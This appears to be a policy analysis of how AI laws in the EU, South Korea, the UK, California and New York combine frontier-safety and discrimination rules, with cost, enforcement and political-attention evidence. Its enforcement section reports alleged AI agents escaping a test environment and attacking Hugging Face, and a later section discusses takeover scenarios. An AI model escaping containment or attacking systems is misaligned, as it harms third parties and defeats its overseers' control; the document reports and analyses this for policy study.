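The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* (2025), the part of the final Code that deals with systemic risk, keeps the four mandatory risks. Developers must also list other risks that might be systemic, and non-discrimination is among the examples they "will draw upon". They then check whether each risk is specific to high-impact capabilities, would significantly affect the EU market and could spread at scale to products built on the model. If a developer concludes that discrimination meets this test, it must decide how much of the risk is acceptable and hold back the model if the risk exceeds that level. But if it concludes that the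 risk is not specific to the most capable models, it can end its assessment there.

The same list of examples includes "economic security", which is the closest the chapter comes to job displacement. A developer could dismiss it in the same way.

Agence Europe's *AI Code of Practice* reported that Benifei and Michael McNamara, another member of the Parliament, welcomed the result as a "compromise" and a first level of protection but worried about how the Commission would implement it. Most of the leading Western developers signed the Code. Meta refused, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. xAI later sued Colorado over its duty to prevent discrimination, so it might also have objected to a mandatory discrimination category in the Code, but the drafters didn't include one.

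### Was the narrow reading correct?

The dispute is over the Act's definition of systemic risk. Such a risk must be "specific to the high-impact capabilities of general-purpose AI models". It must also have a significant impact on the EU market, either because the models reach so many people or because of foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The drafters relied on the word "specific", while the lawmakers relied on the reference to fundamental rights and on a passage in the Act's preamble that names "harmful bias and discrimination" among the risks these models could pose.

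In response to the point about "specific", the lawmakers argued that the Act uses a model's capabilities to decide which models need special rules. Once a model qualifies, they said, its developer must assess all the large-scale risks it poses. On this view, the drafters had confused the test for covering a model with the list of harms to look for.

The drafters' reading fits the definition better, because the definition applies "specific" to the risk itself, and a preamble can help interpret a legal duty but not override it. The audits of hiring and lending models also suggest that most bias is not specific to frontier models, since old and small models showed it too.

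The critics do have one good piece of evidence. CDT cites research which found that larger models can be more prejudiced against speakers of African American English, even though they understand the dialect better. A bias that grows with a model's capabilities is easier to call specific to advanced models.

The drafters' test is also less strict than it appears. They kept harmful manipulation on the mandatory list, although people can produce large amounts of propaganda with older models. The drafters could reply that better models make manipulation much more effective. But the test would then be whether new capabilities make a risk worse, and some kinds of bias might pass it too. Only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the definition means.

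In a statement published with the final Code, the chairs of the European Commission's safety chapter asked the Commission to say clearly that the duties apply only to risks specific to the frontier. They asked for this because they had written the chapter for about 5 to 15 companies and feared that hundreds of models would pass the 10^25 threshold within a few years. A longer list of risks would be much more burdensome if it applied to that many models.

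### The timetable and the delay

Each layer of the Act has its own starting date. In May 2026 negotiators for the Parliament and the member states agreed to postpone the high-risk rules.

| Rules | Original start | Current start |
|---|---|---|
| Banned practices | 2 February 2025 | Unchanged |
| Duties for developers of general-purpose models | 2 August 2025 | Unchanged |
| Commission's power to enforce those duties | 2 August 2026 | Unchanged |
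| High-risk uses such as hiring, credit and public benefits | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI in regulated products such as machinery | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

The Commission can now demand information from frontier developers, evaluate their models, restrict sales and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The rules on biased hiring software will take effect 28 months after the duties for models did.

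The main official reason for the delay was that companies did not yet have the technical standards they needed to comply. The Act requires vendors to examine their data for bias, but leaves European standards bodies to define a good examination. The Commission asked for the standards in 2023 and expected them in 2025, but they were late. Some member states had also not yet chosen the authorities that would enforce the rules. The delay was also part of a wider effort to simplify EU regulation, after complaints that the rules were holding back European companies.

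The Commission first proposed that the high-risk rules start once the standards were ready, or by a final deadline at the latest. The Parliament and the member states preferred fixed dates, which are easier to plan around but mean the rules will apply even if the standards are late again.

The delay will have effects beyond December 2027, because the high-risk rules generally do not apply to a system already on the market unless its maker significantly changes the design. A vendor that sells a hiring tool in November 2027 could avoid the rules for years by leaving it largely unchanged. The Act is stricter with old models, since developers must make those released before August 2025 comply by 2 August 2027, as the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* explains.

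### Did joining the subjects hurt the discrimination rules?

Covering all of these harms in one law put the EU AI Act's discrimination rules at some risk before the Act passed. The Commission's original proposal, from April 2021, dealt mostly with particular uses of AI and had no chapter on general-purpose models. Lawmakers added one after ChatGPT appeared. In November 2023, France, Germany and Italy objected to binding rules for the most powerful models. For several weeks it was unclear whether any of the Act would survive, including the rules on hiring and credit, which had little to do with the dispute. The negotiators reached a deal that December, so the dispute did little damage, but if the bill had failed, the discrimination rules would have failed too.

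The delay agreed in 2026 is harder to blame on the broad scope, because a separate EU law on high-risk uses would have needed the same standards from the same bodies. Frontier developers didn't have to wait for formal standards, since the Code gave them another way to comply.

The frontier and high-risk rules compete for staff less than one might expect of rules in the same Act, because national authorities will mostly enforce the high-risk rules. Still, the frontier rules may have drawn some staff away from the others. The chairs of the Code wrote that the AI Office had excellent people but too few of them, and wanted 200 working on the Act, half of them on AI safety.

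Colorado dropped the duty to prevent discrimination from its separate law, while the EU only postponed its version, which is part of a single broad act. The EU's procedures explain this difference at least as well as the breadth of the act, which a supporter of broad laws could credit with protecting the rules. The Commission has to propose any repeal of part of a regulation, and the Parliament and a large majority of member states normally have to agree. A separate EU law on discrimination by software would have had the same protection.

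The broad scope did harm the discrimination rules in one way. In March 2025 the drafters of the Code justified removing discrimination from its mandatory list partly by pointing to the Act's high-risk rules, which were then due to start in August 2026. In November 2025 the Commission proposed delaying those rules, and the agreement on the delay did not put discrimination back on the list. So until December 2027 the Act does not clearly require developers of frontier models or vendors of hiring tools to test for bias. Europe's older laws on discrimination and data protection still apply.

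Legislators in California and New York had made the same mistake when they left discrimination to other bills, which then failed. A single statute should make this mistake less likely because its drafters can see all the parts at once, but it can still happen if the parts take effect at different times and different people write the details. The EU could have required frontier developers to assess discrimination until the high-risk rules took effect.

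### South Korea's AI Basic Act

South Korea also put both subjects in one law, the AI Basic Act, which passed in December 2024 and took effect on 22 January 2026. Like the EU's law, it has separate duties for sensitive uses and for very large models.

The Korean Act uses the term "high-impact" for AI in sensitive uses such as hiring, loan screening, health care, transport and nuclear power. Companies that supply these systems must manage their risks, arrange human oversight and, as far as is technically possible, explain the results and the main criteria behind them. They must also try to assess the effects on people's fundamental rights beforehand, which is much weaker than a duty to assess them. The Act does not require a bias audit.

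For very large models, the Act requires developers to identify, assess and reduce risks throughout a model's life, and to set up a system for responding to safety incidents. The government set the threshold at 10^26 operations, the same as California's, and added further conditions. When the Act took effect, officials acknowledged that no model yet met all of these criteria, so the requirements for very large models applied to nobody.

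Korean human rights lawyers complained that the Act does little for people harmed by AI. Much of its protection covers "users", in practice often the hospitals, banks and public bodies that buy AI systems, so a rejected job applicant may gain very little. On job displacement, the Act requires the government to plan for changes in work and other parts of society, but it does not require employers to retain, retrain or compensate anyone.

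The Act is in force, but the government promised not to impose fines for at least the first year, so it is too early to judge whether the Act has reduced discrimination or made frontier models safer. The maximum fine is 30 million won (about $20,000). So far the Act mainly shows that a legislature can pass a broad law quickly if the duties are light and the penalties are low.

### The United Kingdom's promised bill

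From 2016, British ministers and parliamentary committees worried mostly about bias, transparency and jobs, and preferred to leave AI to existing regulators, according to *From Turing to Tomorrow* (Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman, 2025). In 2018 a House of Lords committee considered the prospect of superintelligent machines and concluded that the real risks were "far more mundane, yet still pressing". After ChatGPT appeared, the government set up an institute to study the most advanced models and hosted the 2023 summit at Bletchley Park, but it did not regulate the development of those models.

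The Labour Party promised to change this before it won the 2024 election. Its manifesto proposed binding rules for "the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models", which sounds like a frontier safety law. Accounts of the plan soon differed. In early 2025, Caputo expected a bill dedicated to frontier AI that year, while Ritchie and colleagues described a commitment to legislate on both harmful uses and the most powerful systems.

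The government first delayed the narrow bill, partly to see what the Trump administration would do. By June 2025 ministers were talking about a more comprehensive bill for a later session of Parliament. It would also cover the use of copyrighted work to train AI, but not necessarily discrimination or job losses. By early 2026, a year and a half after the election, the government had still not published a bill.

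This at most partly supports Bores's fear that broad bills fail. The narrow version stalled before ministers widened it, so breadth cannot explain the first delay. Widening it may well have prolonged the wait, though, because the government then had to settle a bitter dispute between AI companies and artists before it could regulate the risk of a catastrophe.

Ritchie and colleagues recommend handling the subjects separately, with a flexible regulator for the development of the most advanced AI and updated discrimination law alongside it. They also see a limited but important role for regulators if AI seriously disrupts the labour market. Until Parliament acts, British job applicants must rely on the Equality Act 2010, which prohibits discrimination whether a person or a program makes the decision. Britain also has no safety law specifically for developers of frontier models.

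## What does each scope cost to comply with and enforce?

A frontier safety law binds perhaps a dozen companies, while an automated-decision law can bind thousands. Most of the difference in cost comes from how many companies each law covers, and fairly little from how many harms it covers.

### How many companies each law covers

SB 53's heaviest duties probably apply to between five and fifteen companies. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI almost certainly exceed both the computing and revenue thresholds, and Microsoft, Amazon and a few Chinese companies may too. The count is uncertain because companies rarely disclose how much computation they used. New York should soon have a better count, because from January 2027 large frontier developers there must file a statement identifying themselves and their main owners, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*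 (Pozza, Scott and White, 2026).

California also has the best figures on automated decisions. In 2024 the California Privacy Protection Agency estimated that the state's privacy law covered 52,326 businesses. Its early draft rules on automated decisions applied even to software that substantially helped a person decide. In May 2025 the agency limited them to software that replaces, or substantially replaces, human decision-making. Its staff estimated that this change would exempt 90% of the businesses originally covered, leaving roughly 5,000. The rules still cover decisions about jobs, loans and housing, where the main harms occur.

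### Official cost estimates

The estimates below measure different things, so the last column matters as much as the amounts. The figures for the state's costs under SB 53 come from the Office of Senate Floor Analyses (2025), which advises California's senators on bills. The frontier company's costs are the American Enterprise Institute's estimate of 1,070 to 2,810 hours for New York's RAISE Act, multiplied by an assumed $200 an hour.

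| Law | Who pays | Estimate | What it includes |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's automated-decision rules | About 5,000 businesses | $143 million in the first year, down from $834 million for the earlier draft | Direct compliance with these rules only |
| RAISE Act, before its amendment | Each frontier company | $214,000 to $562,000 at first | Staff time |
| SB 53 | California's Department of Justice | $1.1 million in the first year, then $2 million a year | Eight staff and outside consultants |
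| EU AI Act, high-risk uses | The vendor of a system costing €170,000 | €9,000 to €14,500 | Meeting the requirements and verifying that the system does |
| EU AI Act, high-risk uses | Each deployer | €5,000 to €8,000 a year | Human oversight, where the use calls for it |

On these figures, a frontier law costs each company far more than California's automated-decision rules do, but costs the economy far less. Ten frontier companies at the top of the range would spend about $562,000 each, or $5.6 million in total. The 5,000 businesses under California's rules would spend only about $29,000 each, but 25 times as much in total. For a company with $500 million in annual revenue, $562,000 is about 0.1% of that revenue, while a small lender might find $29,000 harder to pay.

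The privacy agency's larger 2024 estimate, $3.5 billion in the first year, was for its whole package of rules, and more than half of that was for cybersecurity audits. Citing the total as the cost of the automated-decision rules would therefore overstate it.

The EU figures, by contrast, understate the cost of compliance. They come from the European Commission's 2021 proposal, before lawmakers added fundamental rights impact assessments, and they leave out the quality management system that every vendor of high-risk AI must have. A study for the Commission estimated that setting one up would cost a company starting from nothing €193,000 to €330,000, more than the example AI system cost to build.

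Colorado's fiscal notes estimate how a bill affects state and local government, so they can't be used to determine what the state's automated-decision laws cost employers. None of these estimates includes the value of a fairer hiring decision or an avoided catastrophe, so they cannot show whether any of the laws is worth having.

Adding a bias test to a frontier law would cost much less than regulating every employer. Gao and colleagues' hiring audit tested each model on 24,024 pairs of candidates, or 48,048 applications. If each application takes 1,000 tokens and a million tokens cost $10, running the test on one model costs about $480. Designing the test and having lawyers review the results would cost more, but the few companies covered by a frontier law already employ people to do similar work for other risks.

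### Dean Ball's dental practice

The most expensive duty in many automated-decision laws is the impact assessment. Dean Ball, a policy analyst who has since joined OpenAI, argued in detail against using it for general-purpose models. His essay, *Impact Assessments are the Wrong Way to Regulate Frontier AI*, appeared in his newsletter, Hyperdimensional, and addressed Colorado's 2024 act and similar bills in other states.

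Ball grants that an assessment can make sense for a bank that wants software to predict who will repay a loan. The bank would train the software on its past loans, which may reflect discrimination. It knows exactly what the software is for, and the project is already slow and expensive, so a little more paperwork would not add much to the time or cost.

He then imagines a dentist who tries a chatbot for invoices and forms. The chatbot fills in the forms within seconds and designs a system that could cut the office's paperwork time by 80%. Without being asked, it also uses patient records to predict each person's future dental needs and proposes a pricing model that could raise revenue by 11% to 14%.

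Ball argues that these changes could affect the price or availability of care for a protected group, so the dentist would need to write an assessment. It would have to state the system's purpose, intended uses and benefits. But the dentist has only just discovered what the chatbot can do, and she can't get the experience she needs to write the assessment until she has written it. Ball expects managers in a larger company to forbid staff to experiment, monitor how they use AI and stick to an outdated plan to avoid new paperwork.

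The dentist example is weaker than it looks, because Colorado's 2024 act required an assessment only if a system made a consequential decision or was a substantial factor in one. Filling in invoices does not qualify. Setting prices for patients might, but for that the dentist would be using a single-purpose statistical model trained on her own records. That is very close to the bank's loan software, for which Ball thinks an assessment is reasonable. She could try the chatbot on paperwork for months and write an assessment only if she decided to adopt the pricing model.

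The act also exempted many deployers with fewer than 50 full-time employees from having to write assessments, and this exemption would cover most dental practices. But it did not apply if the business used its own data to train the system, so the dentist could lose it by adopting the pricing model. This limit seems sensible, though a dentist might not realise that she had lost the exemption.

Templates would lower the cost of compliance. Canada's federal government uses a standard questionnaire of about 100 questions for its own automated decisions, and Colorado would have let a deployer use one assessment for several comparable systems. A template is most useful when many businesses use the same tool in the same way. It would help a thousand shops that buy the same hiring product more than a dentist whose chatbot has made up false information.

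Ball's argument is stronger for uses that nobody planned. Suppose a shop manager pastes 30 CVs into a chatbot and asks whom to interview. The chatbot is now a substantial factor in a consequential decision, although the company never bought a hiring tool. To comply, the company would have to find out what its managers do with chatbots, which leads to the bans and monitoring that Ball predicts. One reader commented on his essay that a business should understand an AI system before letting it change the business this much. That is a fair point about the pricing model, but the shop manager probably wouldn't think of pasting CVs into a chatbot as changing the business.

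Ball proposes to exempt foundation models such as ChatGPT entirely and to define discrimination by intent. If the exemption also covered products built on those models, a vendor could escape the law by replacing its ranking software with a chatbot. The intent rule would exclude most algorithmic discrimination. A better fix would exempt experiments and clerical tasks, and require the assessment when a company adopts AI as a regular part of hiring, lending or pricing.

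### Are a few large companies easier to oversee?

Ball is much more favourable to rules for frontier developers. In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025), he argues that only a small number of firms build these systems, so the law can deal with them "without a massive near-term boost in state capacity". Caputo adds that training a very large model takes scarce chips and a lot of energy, both of which regulators can track. Tracking chips and energy would not help them find 5,000 employers with a biased hiring tool.

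Both writers also explain how the advantage could disappear. A fixed threshold covers more companies each year as computing becomes cheaper, including small ones that may struggle to comply. Developers can also improve a model through later training or by giving it more time to reason, which makes the size of the first training run a worse guide to its abilities. Caputo warned that regulators who rely on a general sense of which companies matter would then face many more developers.

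DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model released in December 2024, shows how much a threshold can miss. It competed with leading American models of the time. A common approximation is that training takes six operations for each weight the model uses and each token it reads. DeepSeek-V3 uses about 37 billion weights at a time and read 14.8 trillion tokens:

6 × (37 × 10^9) × (14.8 × 10^12) ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 operations

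DeepSeek-V3's training compute was one-thirtieth of California's threshold and one-third of the EU's. A later version, DeepSeek-V3.1, tended to rate women as less urgent than men in Young and Matthews's triage audit. A compute threshold can therefore exclude both a capable model and a biased one, much as Newsom warned in his 2024 veto.

Ball would regulate the company instead of the model. The rules would cover everything a frontier company develops, including small models and those it uses only internally, and its research practices. This would make it easier to add bias rules to a frontier law, because hiring software may run on a large developer's cheap older model. But the law would still not cover small developers or the employers who use their models.

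### Who enforces the laws

In California, developers and members of the public send incident reports to the Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES). The reporting portal, on Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page, also accepts developers' confidential summaries of the risks from using models internally. Cal OES cannot fine anyone, and only the attorney general can sue for a violation, according to the penalty clause reproduced in Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.15*.

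The estimate of eight staff assumed that the attorney general's department would also review the incident reports, a job the final law gave to Cal OES. The department told legislators it would need extra money to cover the cost. Overseeing ten companies for $2 million a year works out to $200,000 per company. At that rate, overseeing the 5,000 businesses covered by the automated-decision rules would cost $1 billion a year, so their regulator has to rely on complaints and occasional checks.

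New York has a better way to fund its new office in the Department of Financial Services, which is to split the running costs among large frontier developers (Davis Polk, 2026). The office can fine developers $1,000 a day for failing to file their ownership statements or pay their share. To penalize more serious violations, such as breaking a published safety framework, the state's attorney general must sue.

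| Enforcer | Main subject | Staff or workload | Main powers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cal OES | Frontier incidents | No published figure for AI staff | Receive reports and publish an anonymised summary |
| California attorney general | Frontier law, consumer protection and civil rights | Eight posts estimated for SB 53 | Investigate and sue |
| New York's new office | Frontier developers | Funded by the developers | Write rules, collect reports and impose small fines |
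| US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission | Job discrimination | Roughly 2,000 staff; about 88,500 new complaints in the 2024 fiscal year | Demand records, negotiate settlements and sue |
| EU AI Office | General-purpose models | More than 125 staff in 2025, not all on safety | Demand information, test models, restrict sales and impose fines |

The commission has far more staff than the AI offices, but each employee has dozens of new complaints a year. Its investigators and economists know how to compare applicants and question an employer's justifications, but they would not be able to judge whether a model's advice on growing a virus was sound. The AI Office can hire engineers to test models, but it does not supervise most hiring tools.

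Governments also have to compete with AI companies for the few people who understand frontier models. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on how to carry out SB 53, lists where its contributors work now. One has moved to Cal OES, and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, who helped lead the California study behind the law, has moved to Anthropic.

### The first year of enforcement

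SB 53's first serious test came in July 2026. The California Attorney General's Office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* (2026) alleges that hundreds of AI agents running on experimental OpenAI models got out of a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, for about two and a half days. It also alleges that OpenAI learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it.

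The state said the attack did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold (Pho, 2026, *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*). A loss of control counts as a reportable incident only if it causes death or bodily injury. That requirement came from late amendments to the bill, which limited some kinds of incident to those that result in harm, according to a California Assembly analysis. Wiener told Pho that choosing the narrower law over SB 1047 had been a mistake. By late August, even OpenAI was asking California to amend SB 53 to "expand safeguards" (Chen, 2026, *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*).

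In September a watchdog group called the Midas Project accused OpenAI of a more straightforward violation. It said the company had released new models without publishing the risk assessments it had promised, including one on loss of control (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*). If that is right, OpenAI may have violated SB 53 by failing to follow its own framework. But the Midas Project cannot sue under SB 53, so any lawsuit would have to come from the attorney general.

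Attorney General Rob Bonta opened a formal investigation of the Hugging Face attack that month and subpoenaed OpenAI at the end of the month (California Attorney General's Office, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). Newsom meanwhile ordered state agencies to develop new safety plans that revived parts of the bill he had vetoed in 2024 (LAist, *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans*, 2026).

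On 16 November Bonta sued OpenAI. The title page of the complaint cites California's unfair competition law and a public nuisance statute, both much older than SB 53. The unfair competition law lets the state rely on violations of other statutes, so the suit may still use SB 53. The older laws also let Bonta ask a court to order OpenAI to stop the dangerous testing, whereas SB 53's penalty clause provides only for fines. *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance'* (Barmann, 2026) reports OpenAI's reply that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified.

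The case weakens the argument that a few large companies are easy to oversee, because the state did not know what was happening inside OpenAI even though the company was well known. The complaint alleges that OpenAI admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, and that it answered subpoenas mostly with public information and redacted messages. OpenAI says it has cooperated. Still, SB 53 was supposed to give the state early information about such risks, and it did not require a report of the most important incident of its first year.

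The suit applies a general law to a frontier developer, much as some argue that civil rights law already covers biased software. General laws can reach these developers, but usually after the harm and only if an official has the time and evidence to sue. New York's and Illinois's frontier laws have not been enforced because they are not yet in effect.

### Could one regulator judge both weapons risk and hiring bias?

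Enforcing rules on catastrophic risk and rules on discrimination involves some of the same work. A regulator has to get access to models, check whether a company's tests were sound, protect confidential information and take uncooperative companies to court. California's attorney general already enforces both SB 53 and civil rights law. Lawyers in these cases must be able to question expert witnesses, but they do not have to be experts on viruses or hiring statistics themselves.

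The work of judging evidence is harder to combine. Testers who assess a model for weapons risk may need security clearances and laboratory experience, and should keep the most dangerous results secret. Investigating hiring discrimination requires applicants' records and knowledge of the job, and investigators often have to explain the results to the people affected. A single agency would need separate teams, although they could share engineers and legal staff.

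New York may end up with something like this. Its Department of Financial Services, which will house the frontier office, told insurers in 2024 to test their AI systems for unfair discrimination in underwriting and pricing. It also regulates cybersecurity at banks, so it has some experience with both discrimination and cybersecurity, but none with pathogens.

A combined agency would also have to protect each team's budget. Discrimination complaints arrive every day, while a frontier office might go months without a serious incident, so managers would be tempted to move its staff to the complaint backlog. After an event like the Hugging Face attack, they would be tempted to move discrimination staff to safety work. Fees from frontier developers, as in New York, could protect the safety team's budget if the law reserved them for that team. The discrimination team would need its own guaranteed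 funding.

Ball would give much of the work to private bodies that the government licenses and oversees. Developers could choose to join and meet a body's standards in return for protection from lawsuits over harm caused by customers who misused their models. He designed the system mainly for physical harm and loss of property, but says it could include algorithmic bias if developers were also protected from civil rights claims. That added protection would leave job applicants worse off, because they may need a lawsuit to find out how hiring software treated them.

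## Do the two causes compete for attention and political support?

People who campaign against biased software or on behalf of displaced workers often say that talk of catastrophe draws attention away from harms AI is already causing. If they are right, even a well-drafted frontier safety law could set back work on discrimination. Some people who worry about catastrophe fear that governments will do less to prevent disasters once "AI safety" includes bias and jobs. If that is true, adding discrimination to a frontier safety law could cause the law to fail.

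### The distraction claim

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on extreme risks, published an open letter asking AI companies to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Three days later Gebru, Bender and two colleagues (2023), who had written a well-known paper on the dangers of large language models, replied in *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots*. They agreed with some of the letter's proposals, such as marking synthetic media, but objected that it focused on imagined "powerful digital minds" and ignored the exploitation of workers, the theft of data and the concentration of power in a few companies. "It is dangerous to distract ourselves with a fantasized AI-enabled utopia or apocalypse," they wrote. They wanted companies to disclose their training data and model designs, and to be held accountable for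 what their products do.

An editorial in the journal *Nature* made a similar argument that June. *Big bang, low bar*, a reply, argues that a terrible enough outcome deserves attention even if it is unlikely. That is a good reason to study catastrophe, but it doesn't settle whether doing so takes attention from other harms.

Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, set out the distraction argument step by step. On their reconstruction, talk of extinction has four effects:

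- it increases hype and investment in AI;
- it lets technology executives dominate policy debates while they promote self-regulation;
- it helps companies steer discussion towards future risks;
- it leads politicians to legislate for future systems.

The next claim in the argument is that these effects distract from present harms. Swoboda and colleagues found this largely unsupported. They argue that ChatGPT's success is a simpler explanation for the investment, and that executives dominated policy debates in other industries long before anyone worried about AI. They also point out that politicians kept acting on deepfakes and bias, and that groups working on present harms kept getting funding. In November 2023, after months of headlines about extinction, ten American foundations pledged more than $200 million for work that was largely about present harms.

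Uuk works at the Future of Life Institute, so he has a stake in the dispute, but he and his co-authors concede there may be some trade-offs. A developer worried about bias might spend money cleaning its training data, which may do little to keep a model under human control.

Some critics of the focus on extinction are less dismissive of long-term risks. In *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, a position paper from the European group AlgorithmWatch, Loi, Müller and Spielkamp (2025) say they take such risks seriously but think extreme positions on both sides weaken AI governance. Noema's *The Illusion Of AI’s Existential Risk* argues that work on present problems can also reduce long-term dangers.

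### Do stories about extinction change what people worry about?

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested the distraction claim in three online experiments with 10,800 people between February and June 2024. Participants saw five news headlines about AI as a threat to humanity, five about its immediate harms, five about its benefits, or, in the control group, none. The headlines were real ones that ChatGPT had rewritten in the style of the *New York Times* so that the groups would read different content in the same tone.

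Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing each kind of harm. In the later experiments they also rated how likely the harm was within ten years and how significant it would be. If stories about extinction distract people from immediate harms, readers of those stories should rate such harms lower than the control group does.

| Experiment | What people rated about immediate harms | Change after extinction headlines | Significant after correction for multiple tests? |
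|---|---|---|---|
| 1: 3,000 people, US | AI's capability to cause them (1–5) | +0.18 | Yes |
| 2: 3,000 people, US and UK | Impact if they happen (1–10) | −0.42 | Narrowly missed |
| 2 | Likelihood (1–10) | +0.36 | No |
| 3: 4,800 people, US | AI's capability to cause them (1–5) | +0.12 | No |
| 3 | AI's capability to cause them (1–10) | +0.14 | No |
| 3 | Impact if they happen (1–10) | +0.11 | No |
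| 3 | Likelihood (1–10) | +0.07 | No |

The only sign of distraction is the fall of 0.42 points in the second experiment, which did not recur in the larger third experiment. The third result is also precise enough to make a fall of more than about 0.2 points on the ten-point scale unlikely. The headlines made people think AI was more capable of causing a catastrophe, but participants in the third experiment still rated immediate harms as more likely than existential ones.

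This is good evidence that reading about extinction does not make people care less about bias or jobs, at least in the short run. But the participants read five headlines once, and had probably seen many like them since ChatGPT appeared. They also rated each harm separately, so they could worry more about one without worrying less about another.

Lawmakers have to choose which issues to work on, because a committee that spends its morning on bioweapons can't spend the same morning on hiring software. A governor who has just signed one AI bill may also feel less pressure to sign another. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of how people come to see AI as humanlike, accepts that the experiments are evidence against distraction in individuals, but says they don't show what happens to political agendas, funding and regulators' attention.

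### What lawmakers and the news talk about

*Meeting the Coming Wave* (Chueri and Törnberg, 2026) provides the best evidence on lawmakers. Chueri and Törnberg collected about 1.5 million speeches given in 33 national parliaments between January 2023 and April 2026, and used a language model to find those about AI and work. Human coders checked a sample. The share of speeches that mentioned AI or related technology rose from 1.06% to 1.70%, and the share of those that dealt with work rose from 18.0% to 33.8%. Multiplying these shares shows that speeches about AI and work tripled as a share of all speeches, from about 0.19% to 0.57%, in the years when warnings about extinction became common.

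So talk of catastrophe did not push jobs out of these debates. But the study did not count speeches about catastrophe, so it can't show whether lawmakers would have said even more about jobs if catastrophe had not come up. The study also covers only work-related discrimination.

Extinction risk does not appear to have displaced everyday harms in news coverage either. *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (2025) compared news stories with a catalogue of risks drawn from academic papers and found that the news emphasized tangible harms more, such as economic damage and misinformation.

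Enthusiasm for AI is a more obvious competitor for lawmakers' attention. When speakers in the 33 parliaments proposed responses to AI's effects on work, 55.2% of the proposals were to promote or invest in AI, 21.8% to regulate or restrict it, 20.6% to provide training, and only 2.3% to compensate workers. *Regulating AI* (2026) found that AI committees set up by American states named job displacement as a risk but discussed risks in far less depth than benefits.

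*Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (Leach, 2026) found much the same in six US Senate hearings on AI oversight in 2023 and 2024. Promises such as curing cancer drew attention away from present harms, as did the beliefs that AI was inevitable and that America had to compete with China. Those beliefs also worked against strict rules to prevent catastrophe. Senator Richard Blumenthal, who chaired the hearings, thought superhuman AI might be only a couple of years away, yet he dismissed a pause in development because he didn't think it would happen. This is one researcher's interpretation of 15 hours of testimony, but it suggests that both causes were losing to the push to develop AI.

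Congress has continued to discuss all of these harms. GovAI's *How Congress Is Approaching AI's Labor Market Impacts* counts six bills on AI's effects on workers between March 2025 and March 2026. In February 2026, a House committee debated whether employers needed new rules on bias and transparency, according to Bloomberg Government's *Lawmakers Weigh Government's Role in Lowering AI Risk to Workers* (2026). *Lawmakers gathered quietly to talk about AI* (Office of Rep. Min, 2026) describes an April roundtable where House members brought up sexual deepfakes and leaks of government data alongside fears of destruction.

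The agenda may have shifted since then. In September, LaCasse (2026) reported in *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* that concern about developers losing control of their models was driving policy proposals in both parties. If concern about catastrophe ever crowds out other subjects, it will most likely be after incidents like these cyberattacks, but it is too early to measure their effect.

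The distraction claim is strongest where limited space forces a choice about what to leave out. Experts drafting the EU's Code of Practice moved discrimination off the list of risks that every frontier developer must assess, and the second International AI Safety Report dropped its section on bias. In both cases the experts said someone else was covering the subject. The evidence from state legislatures is weaker, because the bills on automated decisions that failed while SB 53 and the RAISE Act passed might have failed anyway.

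### Can small harms add up to a catastrophe?

Some writers think the two causes are less separate than this dispute implies. In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, Kasirzadeh (2024) describes two ways AI could cause an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or a collapse from which civilisation never recovers. In the familiar "decisive" version, a superintelligent system escapes control and causes a sudden disaster. In the "accumulative" version, many smaller harms gradually weaken economies, governments and public trust, until an event that a healthier society would have survived causes a collapse. Kasirzadeh compares this to climate change, in which each emission alone does very little damage.

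In her example, set in 2040, automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025. Fake videos and personalised propaganda have made it hard to agree on basic facts, while governments use AI to watch their citizens and profile some of them unfairly. Attackers then use AI to shut down power grids on three continents. Markets crash, riots spread, and people who no longer trust their governments or each other can't organise a recovery. Regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

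If this is a realistic danger, the "single incident" rule in SB 53 is a serious gap, because the accumulative view concerns what happens before such an incident. An earlier paper, *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022), similarly argued that present harms could make other existential risks worse, even if no AI system escaped control.

Kasirzadeh considers the objection that past civilisations collapsed without humanity dying out. She answers that the modern world is much more connected, so a failure in one region can spread everywhere, as COVID-19 did. But connections also let people send food, money and vaccines to a region in trouble. The world economy recovered from COVID-19 despite the enormous harm, so the example shows how a crisis could spread but not why recovery would be impossible.

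It is also hard to say which harms belong in the chain. Almost any social problem could weaken a society, so the theory could justify adding almost anything to a safety law. Kasirzadeh treats this complexity as a reason to monitor harms closely and model how they interact. Legislators would need such evidence to decide which harms to cover. In her example, mass unemployment plays a large part, while unfair treatment by hiring software plays hardly any. The final blow is a huge cyberattack, which SB 53 may already cover if a frontier model carried it out without meaningful human oversight.

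Kasirzadeh recommends central control over the most advanced systems and a network of bodies that watch for harms in particular sectors and share what they find. That is closer to separate laws with good communication between agencies than to a single regulator or one statute for everything.

### Can the two camps agree on policy anyway?

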